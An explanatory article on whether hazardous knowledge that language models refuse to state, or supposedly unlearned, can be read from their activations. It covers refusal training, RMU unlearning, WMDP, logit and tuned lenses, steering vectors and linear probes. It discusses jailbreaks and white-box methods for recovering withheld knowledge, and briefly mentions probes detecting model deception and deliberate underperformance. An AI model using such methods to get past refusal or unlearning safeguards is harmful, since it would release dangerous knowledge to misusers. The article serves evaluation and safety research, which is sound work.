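# Reading refused or unlearned hazardous knowledge from a model's activations

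## What counts as refused or unlearned knowledge, and why read it from activations?

Large language models learn facts from their training text. Much of that text comes from the open internet, so it includes facts about pathogens, toxic chemicals and breaking into computers. To stop a finished model from sharing these facts, developers mainly either train it to refuse certain questions or train it further in the hope that it loses the facts. Evaluators then mostly check the result by asking the model questions and reading its replies.

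A model's reply is the last step of a long calculation, and anyone with a copy of the model can inspect the earlier steps. Researchers have built tools that read the intermediate numbers, called activations, turn them into words, or change them while the model runs. They can use these tools to investigate whether the activations still contain a fact that the model will not state or has supposedly unlearned, and whether finding it there gives anyone more than a well-chosen prompt would.

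### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Zephyr-7B, a small open model often used in unlearning experiments, has about seven billion of them, and they stay the same whatever a user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights for a particular input. They change with the input and are lost when the reply ends unless someone saves them.

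Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that stacks the calculation in layers. Gaperon, the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. This running list is the residual stream. It starts out as a code for the token itself, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information over from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token's list separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, note that MLPs often do the work of retrieving facts. They write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as

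$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting code and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are whatever the two parts of layer $k$ contributed. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The sum matters for what follows. A late layer can cancel an early contribution by adding its opposite, but it cannot reach back and prevent it, so anyone who looks at the stream before that point still sees the contribution.

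Suppose the prompt "The capital of Australia is" splits into five tokens. A model of Gaperon's size computes 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 residual-stream numbers for each token, about 655,000 in all, before it produces a word. After the last layer, it multiplies the final token's numbers by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If training went well, "Canberra" gets the highest probability. The prompt "The capital of Austria is" has a different answer, so some of the 655,000 numbers must differ between the two prompts.

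The weights hold the fact permanently, but finding it there is laborious. Researchers have traced individual facts to particular parts of the weights, as Barez and colleagues recount, but the weights hold everything at once, in no order that a person could search. A question makes the model bring together the relevant knowledge in its activations. Reading activations therefore still involves asking the question, but the reader doesn't wait for the model's answer.

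### Stated, refused, unlearned, never learned

Suppose a developer wants a model never to tell anyone the capital of Australia. Before the developer does anything, the model answers "Canberra" when a user asks.

Refused knowledge is information that a model still has but has been trained not to give. After pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers reward replies that decline a certain kind of request until declining becomes the most probable response. Barez and colleagues report an argument from two 2024 papers that such training often acts as a "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them in place. The plainest evidence for this view comes from jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what developers trained it to refuse. If a jailbreak that never mentions Canberra gets a model to name it as Australia's capital, the model already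 had that fact.

Unlearning aims to go further than refusal training. It is later training that tries to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest, so that a jailbreak would find nothing to release. The best-known method, RMU, scrambles the activations that text on the forbidden topic produces. Under the strict standard in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), unlearning succeeds only if nobody can distinguish the unlearned model from one retrained on the same data without the forbidden part. Retraining a large model for this comparison is rarely practical, so researchers rely on indirect tests. "Unlearned" therefore means only that a developer has applied unlearning, and the knowledge may still be there. The paper tests whether unlearning erases hazardous knowledge or only hides it, much as refusal training does.

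The remaining possibility is that the model never learned the fact, because the training text omitted it or mentioned it too rarely. Some developers try to achieve this by filtering dangerous documents out of the data. A model that never learned a fact is also a useful control for testing reading tools. If a tool outputs "Canberra" for a model whose training data never contained the word, the answer came from the tool or the person who built it.

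Refused and unlearned knowledge can be hard to tell apart from a model's outputs. Łucki and colleagues compared the original Zephyr-7B with a version that had gone through RMU and a version they had trained to refuse questions on the same subjects. They gave all three a four-option biology test and took the option letter with the highest probability as the answer, ignoring what the models wrote so that refusals wouldn't interfere with the scoring. The original scored 64.4%, the RMU version 29.9% and the refusing version 27.9%, where guessing scores 25%.

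On that evidence, the model that refuses looks, if anything, more ignorant than the model that underwent unlearning. This is partly because of how the team trained it. Each example on a hazardous topic used a refusal as the preferred reply and the correct answer as the rejected one, which would make the correct answer less likely as well as the refusal more likely. Whatever the cause, a score near chance could mean that the model is refusing to give a fact, has unlearned it or never knew it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced RMU, also tested the activations, on the reasoning that a model may hold more knowledge than its output scores show.

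### WMDP, and what its scores stand for

The biology test in that comparison is part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option questions that Li and colleagues published to measure knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. The version that Łucki and colleagues used has 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. A small chemistry part brings the public release to 3,668 questions, the total given in *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Li and colleagues count 4,157, with 1,520 on biology and 2,225 on cybersecurity, so scores from different papers may be based on slightly different sets of questions.

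Academics and technical consultants wrote the WMDP questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000 to make. The questions test knowledge that comes before, is closely related to or forms part of hazardous knowledge, because a public list of questions about how to build a weapon would itself be hazardous. Experts flagged sensitive items for removal, and lawyers reviewed the rest against US export controls. A WMDP score therefore measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly.

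Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, using 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for the proxy in biology. Li and colleagues describe no such check for cybersecurity.

They also say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge that would help a malicious user, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. But as the refusing model's 27.9% suggests, a low score shows only that the knowledge did not reach the output when the question was asked that way. The format can also make models look more capable than they are, because picking the right answer from four is easier than producing it without being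 shown any options, and only the second would be of much use to someone who did not already have the list.

If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options, a score of $s$ per cent means it knows the answers to a share $(s-25)/75$ of the questions. On that assumption, the original Zephyr-7B knew about 53% of the biology answers and the RMU version about 7%. The assumption is crude, because a model with partial knowledge can rule out one or two options. Pure guessing over 1,273 questions would usually score within about two and a half points of 25%, so 29.9% is a little better than guessing and 27.9% is only just outside that range.

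Zephyr-7B had less cybersecurity knowledge to remove or recover. Li and colleagues measured it at 42.9% on the cybersecurity questions before any unlearning, which by the same formula means it knew about a quarter of the answers. Łucki and colleagues concentrate on biology because the small gap makes the cybersecurity results volatile.

### Levels of access

A model's owner, if it has one, decides how much of it other people can inspect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. A person with black-box access can only send inputs and analyse outputs. A person with white-box access has full access to the system, including the weights and activations, and can train the model further. Grey-box access covers the range in between, such as seeing the model's probabilities or some of its activations.

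For withheld knowledge, the important distinction is whether a person can access the model's internals at all, because someone who receives the activations of a single layer can already try to read facts from them. It is therefore convenient to call any ability to read or change activations or weights white-box access, even where Casper and colleagues would call it grey-box. Output probabilities are a borderline case. Li and colleagues assume that an ordinary API customer receives them along with the text, and WMDP depends on them to pick an answer option.

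Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. For a closed model, only some of the developer's staff, anyone who steals the weights, and occasionally an outside evaluator have that access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. They argue that deeper access would catch dangerous capabilities that questioning the model misses, but acknowledge that it would also raise the risk of tampering and theft. They describe a compromise called structured access, which lets evaluators run some internal tools through an interface without holding the weights.

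Someone with access to a model's internals can read the activations, change them, or retrain the weights, and each method supports a different conclusion.

Reading activations doesn't change the model's computation. If a simple classifier can tell from the activations which answer is right, the activations contain information that correlates with the right answer, but the model may not use that information. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that such classifiers can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. Because each token has thousands of activation values, a classifier can also rely on a coincidental pattern, so the review recommends testing it on material unlike its training examples.

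Steering changes a model's activations by adding or removing a vector while the model runs, without changing its weights. Łucki and colleagues reasonably infer that such methods can reach only knowledge that the weights still hold. This inference is safest when the same simple change is applied to every question, because a vector made separately for each question by someone who knows the answers could introduce those answers.

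Retraining is the hardest of the three to interpret, because it can teach a model new facts as well as uncover ones it already has. Researchers who use it as evidence of retained knowledge keep the training material small or unrelated to the subject, so that it cannot supply the missing facts, and measure how quickly the model regains its old scores.

### Microscope AI and the question of containment

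The idea of getting knowledge out of a model by looking inside it, without letting it answer or act, predates WMDP by several years. Safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The post is Hubinger's interpretation of conversations with Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. In Hubinger's account, Olah thought people concerned with safety had too readily accepted that advanced AI must take the form of agents, systems that act in the world. He suggested instead training a model to predict a large body of data, inspecting it to find out what it has learned, and letting people use that insight to decide what to do.

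He called this microscope AI and contrasted it with Google Translate, which gives its user a translation. A microscope would give access to all the knowledge of languages that the system absorbed in order to translate. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, reduced the plan to two steps. Developers train a predictive model while using transparency tools to check that it is not pursuing some goal of its own, and then use similar tools to understand what it learned about the data.

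According to Hubinger, Olah thought that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and he had more hope for using interpretability tools to audit models before release. Hubinger left open whether anyone can cleanly separate prediction from goal-seeking inside a model, and how hard it would be to extract what the model knows. The 2019 post also considers the concern that interpretability research as a whole might speed up AI progress.

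Another drawback of Microscope AI is that tools good enough to extract a model's useful knowledge could extract its dangerous knowledge too. The plan is meant to be safe because nobody deploys the model, so it can't take actions or answer questions from the public. But a model that predicts biology papers well has learned about vaccines and the diseases they prevent from the same papers, and nothing about the tools limits them to the harmless part. So the decision not to deploy the model would not by itself contain its dangerous knowledge. Containment would depend on who can access the weights and activations, and on what the developers put in the training data.

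How much this should worry anyone depends on how good the tools are. Olah had in mind something like running a compiler backwards to turn an entire network into code that people could read, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel. No tool available today comes near that. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* observes that a classifier trained to find a concept in activations finds only concepts someone was already looking for, and a person who has to know the answer before searching for it gains much less by finding it.

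## How do probes, lenses and steering work, and what must their user already know?

A model's activations are long lists of numbers, and the common tools for turning them into an answer require very different amounts of prior knowledge. A logit lens needs only the model and a prompt. Steering needs two sets of prompts that differ in some behaviour. A linear probe needs correct answers to many questions like the one its user wants answered.

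An invented model, small enough to compute by hand, illustrates each tool. Its residual stream has two numbers per token, and its vocabulary has three words. The output matrix has one vector per word: Paris (1,1), Rome (1,0) and Lyon (0,1). The first number roughly represents "capital city" and the second "French", though real models seldom have such tidy axes. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the residual stream is (1,2) at the middle layer. The later layers add (0,−3), so the stream ends at (1,−1).

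### The logit lens

A model normally applies its output matrix once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the stream at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is one token's residual stream activations at layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the model's rescaling step and $W$ is the output matrix. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. This gives a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one.

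In the invented model, if we leave out the rescaling, the middle-layer stream gives Paris a logit of 1×1 + 2×1 = 3, Lyon 2 and Rome 1. The table shows the resulting probabilities, the model's actual output probabilities, and its output probabilities after someone adds (0,3) to the stream.

| | Stream | Paris | Rome | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens at the middle layer | (1, 2) | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
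| Normal output | (1, −1) | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| Output after adding (0, 3) | (1, 2) | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |

When asked for the capital of France, the model answers "Rome", but a person using the lens sees "Paris" without having to know the answer already. This is the most attractive case for reading activations, though it is unusual, at least in models that nobody has trained to withhold anything.

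Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested the lens on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using prompts with one-token answers such as "Paris is the capital of". On 564 geography prompts, the model's top answer was right 60.1% of the time, and the lens, at its best layer, was right 28.0% of the time. On the prompts that the model got wrong, the lens had the right answer in just 0.9% of cases. On four other kinds of question, including arithmetic and opposites, that figure never exceeded 17%. So when an ordinary model gets something wrong, the lens rarely finds the right answer. It might still catch an answer that late layers suppress, but only if the suppression came very late, because across four model families the lens read almost nothing correctly until about the last quarter of the layers.

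One problem with the lens is that the output matrix fits the last layer's stream, and earlier layers may arrange the same information differently. The lens dates from a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2. It works poorly on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often just the word the model had last read. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some words. At most layers, its average word probabilities were 4 to 5 bits away from the model's final ones. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models of very different sizes are 0.0068 bits apart.

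Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer before applying the output matrix:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\right)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ are trained on ordinary text to match the model's own final probabilities as closely as possible, so the user still needs no correct answers. Belrose and colleagues chose this target because training a correction only to match the model does not reward it for learning facts that the model lacks.

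In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned lens decoded 30% to 36% of tokens correctly in the middle layers, compared with 5% to 8% for the ordinary lens. But because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, it can learn to reproduce the suppression of withheld knowledge. If the invented model's later layers added (0,−3) on every prompt, the best correction would also add (0,−3), and the tuned lens would show "Rome" where the plain lens showed "Paris". Suppression that affects only a few topics would have little influence on training with general text, so the effect may be small in practice.

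Both lenses can also miss information. According to *PatchLens* (2026), later layers may overwrite the top-ranked word, and information the model relies on may never show up as a top-ranked word. If "Paris" doesn't appear, the model may still have the fact.

### Steering

Lenses leave the model's calculation alone. Steering changes it, and needs a vector to do so. The usual recipe takes $N$ pairs of prompts, where $x_i^+$ shows some behaviour and $x_i^-$ doesn't, and averages the difference in activations:

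$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\right), \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Activation Addition, an early method, used a single pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) recounts. To remove a behaviour, the user subtracts the vector or deletes the part of the stream that points along it. The model then writes ordinary text with its altered activations.

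Suppose the user of the invented model collects some prompts about French places, with an average stream of (0.5, 2), and some about places elsewhere, with an average of (0.5, −1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (0, 3). Adding this difference to the final stream restores (1, 2), and the model answers "Paris". Removing the "French" direction from (1, 2) instead leaves (1, 0), and Paris and Rome tie.

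The user supplied "French" and the model supplied "capital". On its own, the vector (0,3) would give Paris and Lyon the same logit. Their logits differ because of the 1 in the first position, which the model had computed itself. A user who added (3,3) would have supplied both "French" and "capital". With a stream of (1,−1), as for a question about Italy, that vector also produces "Paris", with a probability of about 87%.

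Something similar happens in real models. Billa built a vector from prompts with the answer "Paris" and added it to prompts with the answer "London". OLMo-2-1B-Instruct then completed "The capital of England is" with "Paris". The model could presumably have answered correctly without the vector, and the steered answer shows only what the vector contained. Using one fixed vector for a general behaviour, such as answering plainly, largely avoids this problem. Steering with random vectors of the same length is a useful further check because it shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) includes this check.

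In principle, a user can steer a model without knowing any answers, as long as they can write prompts that show the behaviour and prompts that don't. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) calls this dependence on contrasting examples an inherent limitation of current methods, though such pairs are easy to write. Steering is also erratic, which creates a requirement that is harder to meet.

In the invented model, the later layers always add the same thing. Real layers respond to a changed stream, so steering can have no effect or the opposite of the intended one. In tests with several kinds of training prompt, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that 29% to 43% of samples moved in the wrong direction, even though the average moved in the right one. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked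 for the cause using 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and found that steering was more reliable when the differences from the individual pairs pointed in similar directions. If one pair gives (0,3) and another (3,0), the average is (1.5,1.5), which matches neither. Braun argues that some behaviours don't correspond to any single direction, so one vector can't capture them.

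The choice of source activations also affects how well steering works. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed on three open models and changed only which activations they averaged. Average success on tasks such as making a model mention cats or answer in emoji ranged from about 20% to 48%. These are best-case figures, because the researchers searched over layers and strengths for every condition and kept the highest score.

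A search like that needs a way to score the results. Ye and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the text mentioned cats and was still readable. A user looking for a fact they don't know has no such judge. Different settings will produce different answers, and the user can't tell from the text which one is true.

### Linear probes

A linear probe learns a rule for predicting a label from activations. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, use ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

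$$\hat{w} = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top y$$

Each row of $A$ holds one training item's activations, and $y$ holds the items' correct labels. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. $\hat{w}$ has one weight for each number in the stream. To predict a new item's label, the user multiplies its activations by these weights and sums the products. The penalty is needed because the stream usually has more numbers than the user has items. With 4,096 numbers and 500 items, infinitely many sets of weights can fit the labels, and the formula has no unique solution without $\lambda$.

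In the invented model, suppose the user wants to predict whether a city is French. A prompt about Lyon gives the activations (0,1), which the user labels 1, and a prompt about Rome gives (1,0), labeled 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the probe's weights are (0, ½). The probe gives 1, meaning French, on the middle-layer stream (1,2), but −½ on the final stream (1,−1). It therefore detects in the middle layer that the city is French, which the output lacks, but it doesn't identify the city as Paris. To label the prompts, the user had to know where Lyon and Rome are.

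This requirement is a small obstacle for geography but a much larger one for information that a person doesn't have and is trying to obtain. Shrivastava and Holtzman tested whether the answers that models refuse to give can be predicted from the activations of a harmless sentence, and often they could. To get their labels, they first used jailbreaks to make the models answer. This was a sensible way to test whether the information is there, but a poor way to get it, since anyone following the same steps would have most of the answers before training the probe. They also trained a probe for every layer and reported the best layer's score, which makes the results look somewhat better than if they had chosen a single layer in advance.

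The labelled items also have to resemble the new ones closely. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations to detect deception in role-playing scenarios. On scenarios where the model deliberately underperforms, the probe had an AUROC of 0.606. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on labelled examples of deliberate underperformance scored 0.869, so the activations held information that the first probe mostly missed. Both probes targeted deception, and labels for one kind of hazardous fact would presumably transfer no better to another kind.

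The need for labels has a partial exception. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that a transformer's parts read the residual stream largely through linear maps, so any feature those parts use must lie along consistent directions. In support, they trained a tiny transformer on modular arithmetic with a non-linear output stage in place of the usual output matrix. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on its activations reached only about 20%, except in training runs where the model settled on a regular circular arrangement of the numbers.

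By the same argument, the word "France" should itself provide the direction for France. Saurez and colleagues compared the activations of country names with those of descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 91.5% of the model's attention heads (the separate units that make up attention), the names lined up better with descriptions of their own country than with those of others. A classifier built this way needs no labelled examples, but its user still has to list the possible answers. It only matches activations to the answers on that list, so it is less useful the less the user knows about what the answer might be.

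### Has the probe found the fact or learned it?

A probe trained on enough labels may learn the subject from the labels and use the activations only to tell the items apart. A high score would then reflect what its trainer knew.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the standard check for whether a probe is memorising its labels. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "the" might always count as tag 17. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang called the part-of-speech score minus the control score selectivity.

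A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity (the gap between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Since the network did so well on random tags, it could have memorised nearly everything, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Researchers favour linear probes because of results like these, though Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that linearity guarantees nothing.

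Restricting a probe to be linear offers less protection in a wide model. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show mathematically that if a network is wide enough, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of its input, even when the network's weights are random. In their simulation, the probe on a random network was nearly perfect by a width of about 100, and a language model's residual stream is many times wider. They propose also predicting the activations from the property, to measure how much of the variation in the activations it explains. In a wide simulated network, the property explained 99% of the variation after suitable training and about 20% with random weights. The real models they tested were vision models, which fell in between.

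This worry is smaller for facts than for grammar. A random network can pass on only what is already in the prompt, and a country's name doesn't contain its capital. If a probe predicts facts correctly for countries that weren't in its training data, some of that knowledge probably came from the model, unless there is a shortcut. For instance, city names that end in "-ville" or "-grad" reveal a lot about where the cities are, and the correct options in a multiple-choice test might tend to be longer than the wrong ones.

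Different controls catch different faults. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the labels in its geography tests, trained the probe again, and averaged over ten repeats. For numerical predictions, it reported one minus the ratio of the real error to the shuffled error. If a probe put cities 500 km out on average and the shuffled version 2,000 km out, the score would be 0.75. Shuffling exposes a probe that can fit arbitrary labels, but it also breaks the link between the labels and shortcuts such as name endings, so a probe that relies on those shortcuts would still pass. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore calls for a second control, the strongest possible classifier based only on surface differences in the text, and counts only what the activations add beyond it.

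Researchers who suspect that a probe relies on a particular shortcut can build a control for it. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. All 50 of the main probes beat a control that can learn only how often each position succeeds, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

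Controls can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on randomly assigned tags, which would make it look unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. Contrary to the standard interpretation, activations can help even with a random task, because they record which word the model is reading, and that is most of what a probe needs to memorise a tag for each word. A low selectivity score is therefore inconclusive, and Barez and colleagues also interpret it cautiously.

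Billa's geography test shows how hard it is to tell whether a trained tool reads knowledge from a model or learns it during training. Besides the lens, Billa trained a small neural network to correct the activations before they reached the output matrix. It named the right word on every geography prompt, while the model alone did so on only 60.1%. Billa interprets this to mean that the activations hold the answers in a form the output matrix can't yet use. But the network had about 2.4 million adjustable weights and was trained on 80% of a few hundred geography prompts, so it could also have learned some geography itself. We can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right, and Hewitt and Liang's results for small neural networks are a reason to be suspicious of Billa's.

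Even a valid probe result can concern information that the model never uses. In Billa's experiments, a linear classifier scored above 93% at every layer, including the earliest ones, where steering had no effect on the answer. *Excess Separability*, drawing on Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), notes that a probe that finds nothing shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at the location probed.

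### How much each tool can yield

Even with every control in place, the tools differ in how much information they can return. This can be roughly compared in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| Tool | What the user supplies | What one use returns | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a four-option question | Correct answers to similar questions, and the options | One of four letters | 2 bits |
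| Probe for a number | Correct values for similar items | One estimate | Depends on accuracy |
| Logit or tuned lens | A prompt (and ordinary text, for the tuned lens) | One token, with probabilities | About 18 bits |
| Steering | Two contrasting sets of prompts | Text of any length | None of this kind |

Choosing among four options gives at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Perfect answers to the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP would give 2,546 bits, about as much as 318 characters of plain text. Real scores yield far less. Zephyr-7B's 64.4% before unlearning gives about half a bit per question if its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. The questions and options contain the rest of the content.

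A probe that estimates numbers doesn't provide much more information. If its estimates correlate at 0.8 with the true values and both follow a bell curve, each estimate conveys about 0.7 bits. That is roughly enough to tell whether a value is above or below average, with some mistakes.

A lens can return any entry in the model's vocabulary, which for Gemma-2-2B has about 256,000 entries. This is where the 18 bits come from. Some answers, like "Paris", fit in one token, but many are longer, and many single words take several tokens. A longer answer needs a separate reading for each token, with the earlier tokens already in the prompt, so a mistake in the first reading spoils the later ones. Billa tested the lens only on single-token answers and left longer ones for later work, and no lens reading comes close to an explanation or a set of steps.

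Of probes, lenses and steering, only steering produces explanations, because the altered model still writes text in the usual way. (Activation verbalisers also produce free text, but a second model writes it.) The text from steering can be as long and detailed as an ordinary reply, and it can contain the same kinds of errors, plus any that the steering introduced. A reader who doesn't know the subject has to check it as they would any other reply.

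## Does a model still represent what it refuses to say?

A model can fail to state a fact without refusing, often because it gets an ordinary question wrong. Researchers have studied these errors closely because the answers are public and can be checked, and the results give some idea of what to expect from refused questions. If researchers can read the right answer from a model's activations when it gives a wrong one, they may also be able to read an answer that developers have trained it to withhold.

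### Facts that a model recognises but doesn't say

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, begin by defining what it means for a model to know a fact. They take a question, collect right answers and plausible wrong ones, and pair every right answer with every wrong one. Some scoring method $S$ then gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge, according to that method, is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher number:

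$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, $a$ is a right answer, $\tilde a$ is a wrong one, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Counting pairs keeps the result from depending on a single reply, which might have been different with other settings.

Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a clearly higher average $K$ than any score computed from its outputs. They couldn't test every possible output score, so they used three. These were the probability that the model would write the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would say yes when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. Their activation score came from a linear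 probe on the model's activations as it processed a question and a proposed answer together.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The question has two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a 76% probability, so the probability of writing each answer ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. The length-adjusted version ranked two correctly, the self-check five, and the probe all eight.

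The full experiment used about 1,700 questions and the chat versions of three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions asked for spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess, and each question had a single right answer. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had a different, larger model judge them. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, after removing overlaps with the test questions, so it couldn't have learned the test answers from its labels.

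The probe ranked answers better than the best output score for every model and every type of question, with an average relative gap of 40%. If the best output score had ranked half of the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best output score was always the self-check, and Llama's gap was small because its self-check worked well. Anyone who proposes an answer and asks the model to check it can therefore get some of the information that the model fails to write.

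For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list by hand whenever the model hadn't produced it in the form their dataset used, which happened for 64% of questions. For 9% of all questions, the probe then ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when they also required that the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

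Luck probably doesn't explain many of these cases. It could explain some if the right answer were compared with only a few wrong ones, but the questions about spouses have about 315,000 judged answers, an average of more than 200 per question for each model. A few questions with very many answers may account for much of that total.

The model had some way of recognising these answers, but somebody else had to supply them. The difference this makes is clear from how often each way of choosing an answer gave a correct one, averaged over the three models:

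| How the answer is chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's ordinary single reply | 21.2% |
| The sampled answer with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| The sampled answer that the probe ranks highest | 23.7% |
| The probe's choice after the right answer joins the list | 32.0% |

Someone who doesn't know the answer can use only the first three methods. For that person, the probe improves on the output probabilities by 1.4 percentage points. Gemma, which had the largest gap between internal and external knowledge, gained the least from the probe, rising from 22.7% to 23.7%. A model can therefore have a lot of hidden knowledge in this sense, while someone with no candidate answers to test can extract very little of it.

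### Hidden, or only on the wrong side of a cutoff?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, 1,200 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did. The model answered "yes" to all 1,200, so it scored 50%, yet a linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964 on types of argument that weren't in the probe's training data.

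The model's outputs, like its activations, contained information about whether a conclusion was valid. Its logit for "yes" generally exceeded its logit for "no" by more when the conclusion was valid, and classifying conclusions by that difference, without a probe, gave an AUROC of 0.887. Suppose the difference was about 5 for valid conclusions and about 3 for invalid ones. The model would always say "yes" because both are above zero, but moving the cutoff from 0 to 4 would sort them correctly. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single cutoff on some types of argument and applied it to others, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, and letting the model reason at length before answering raised it to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%.

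The probe still outperformed the logits, but its advantage shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in Qwen3-8B. On this evidence, a customer who receives output probabilities, or who writes a better prompt, could get nearly everything the probe found.

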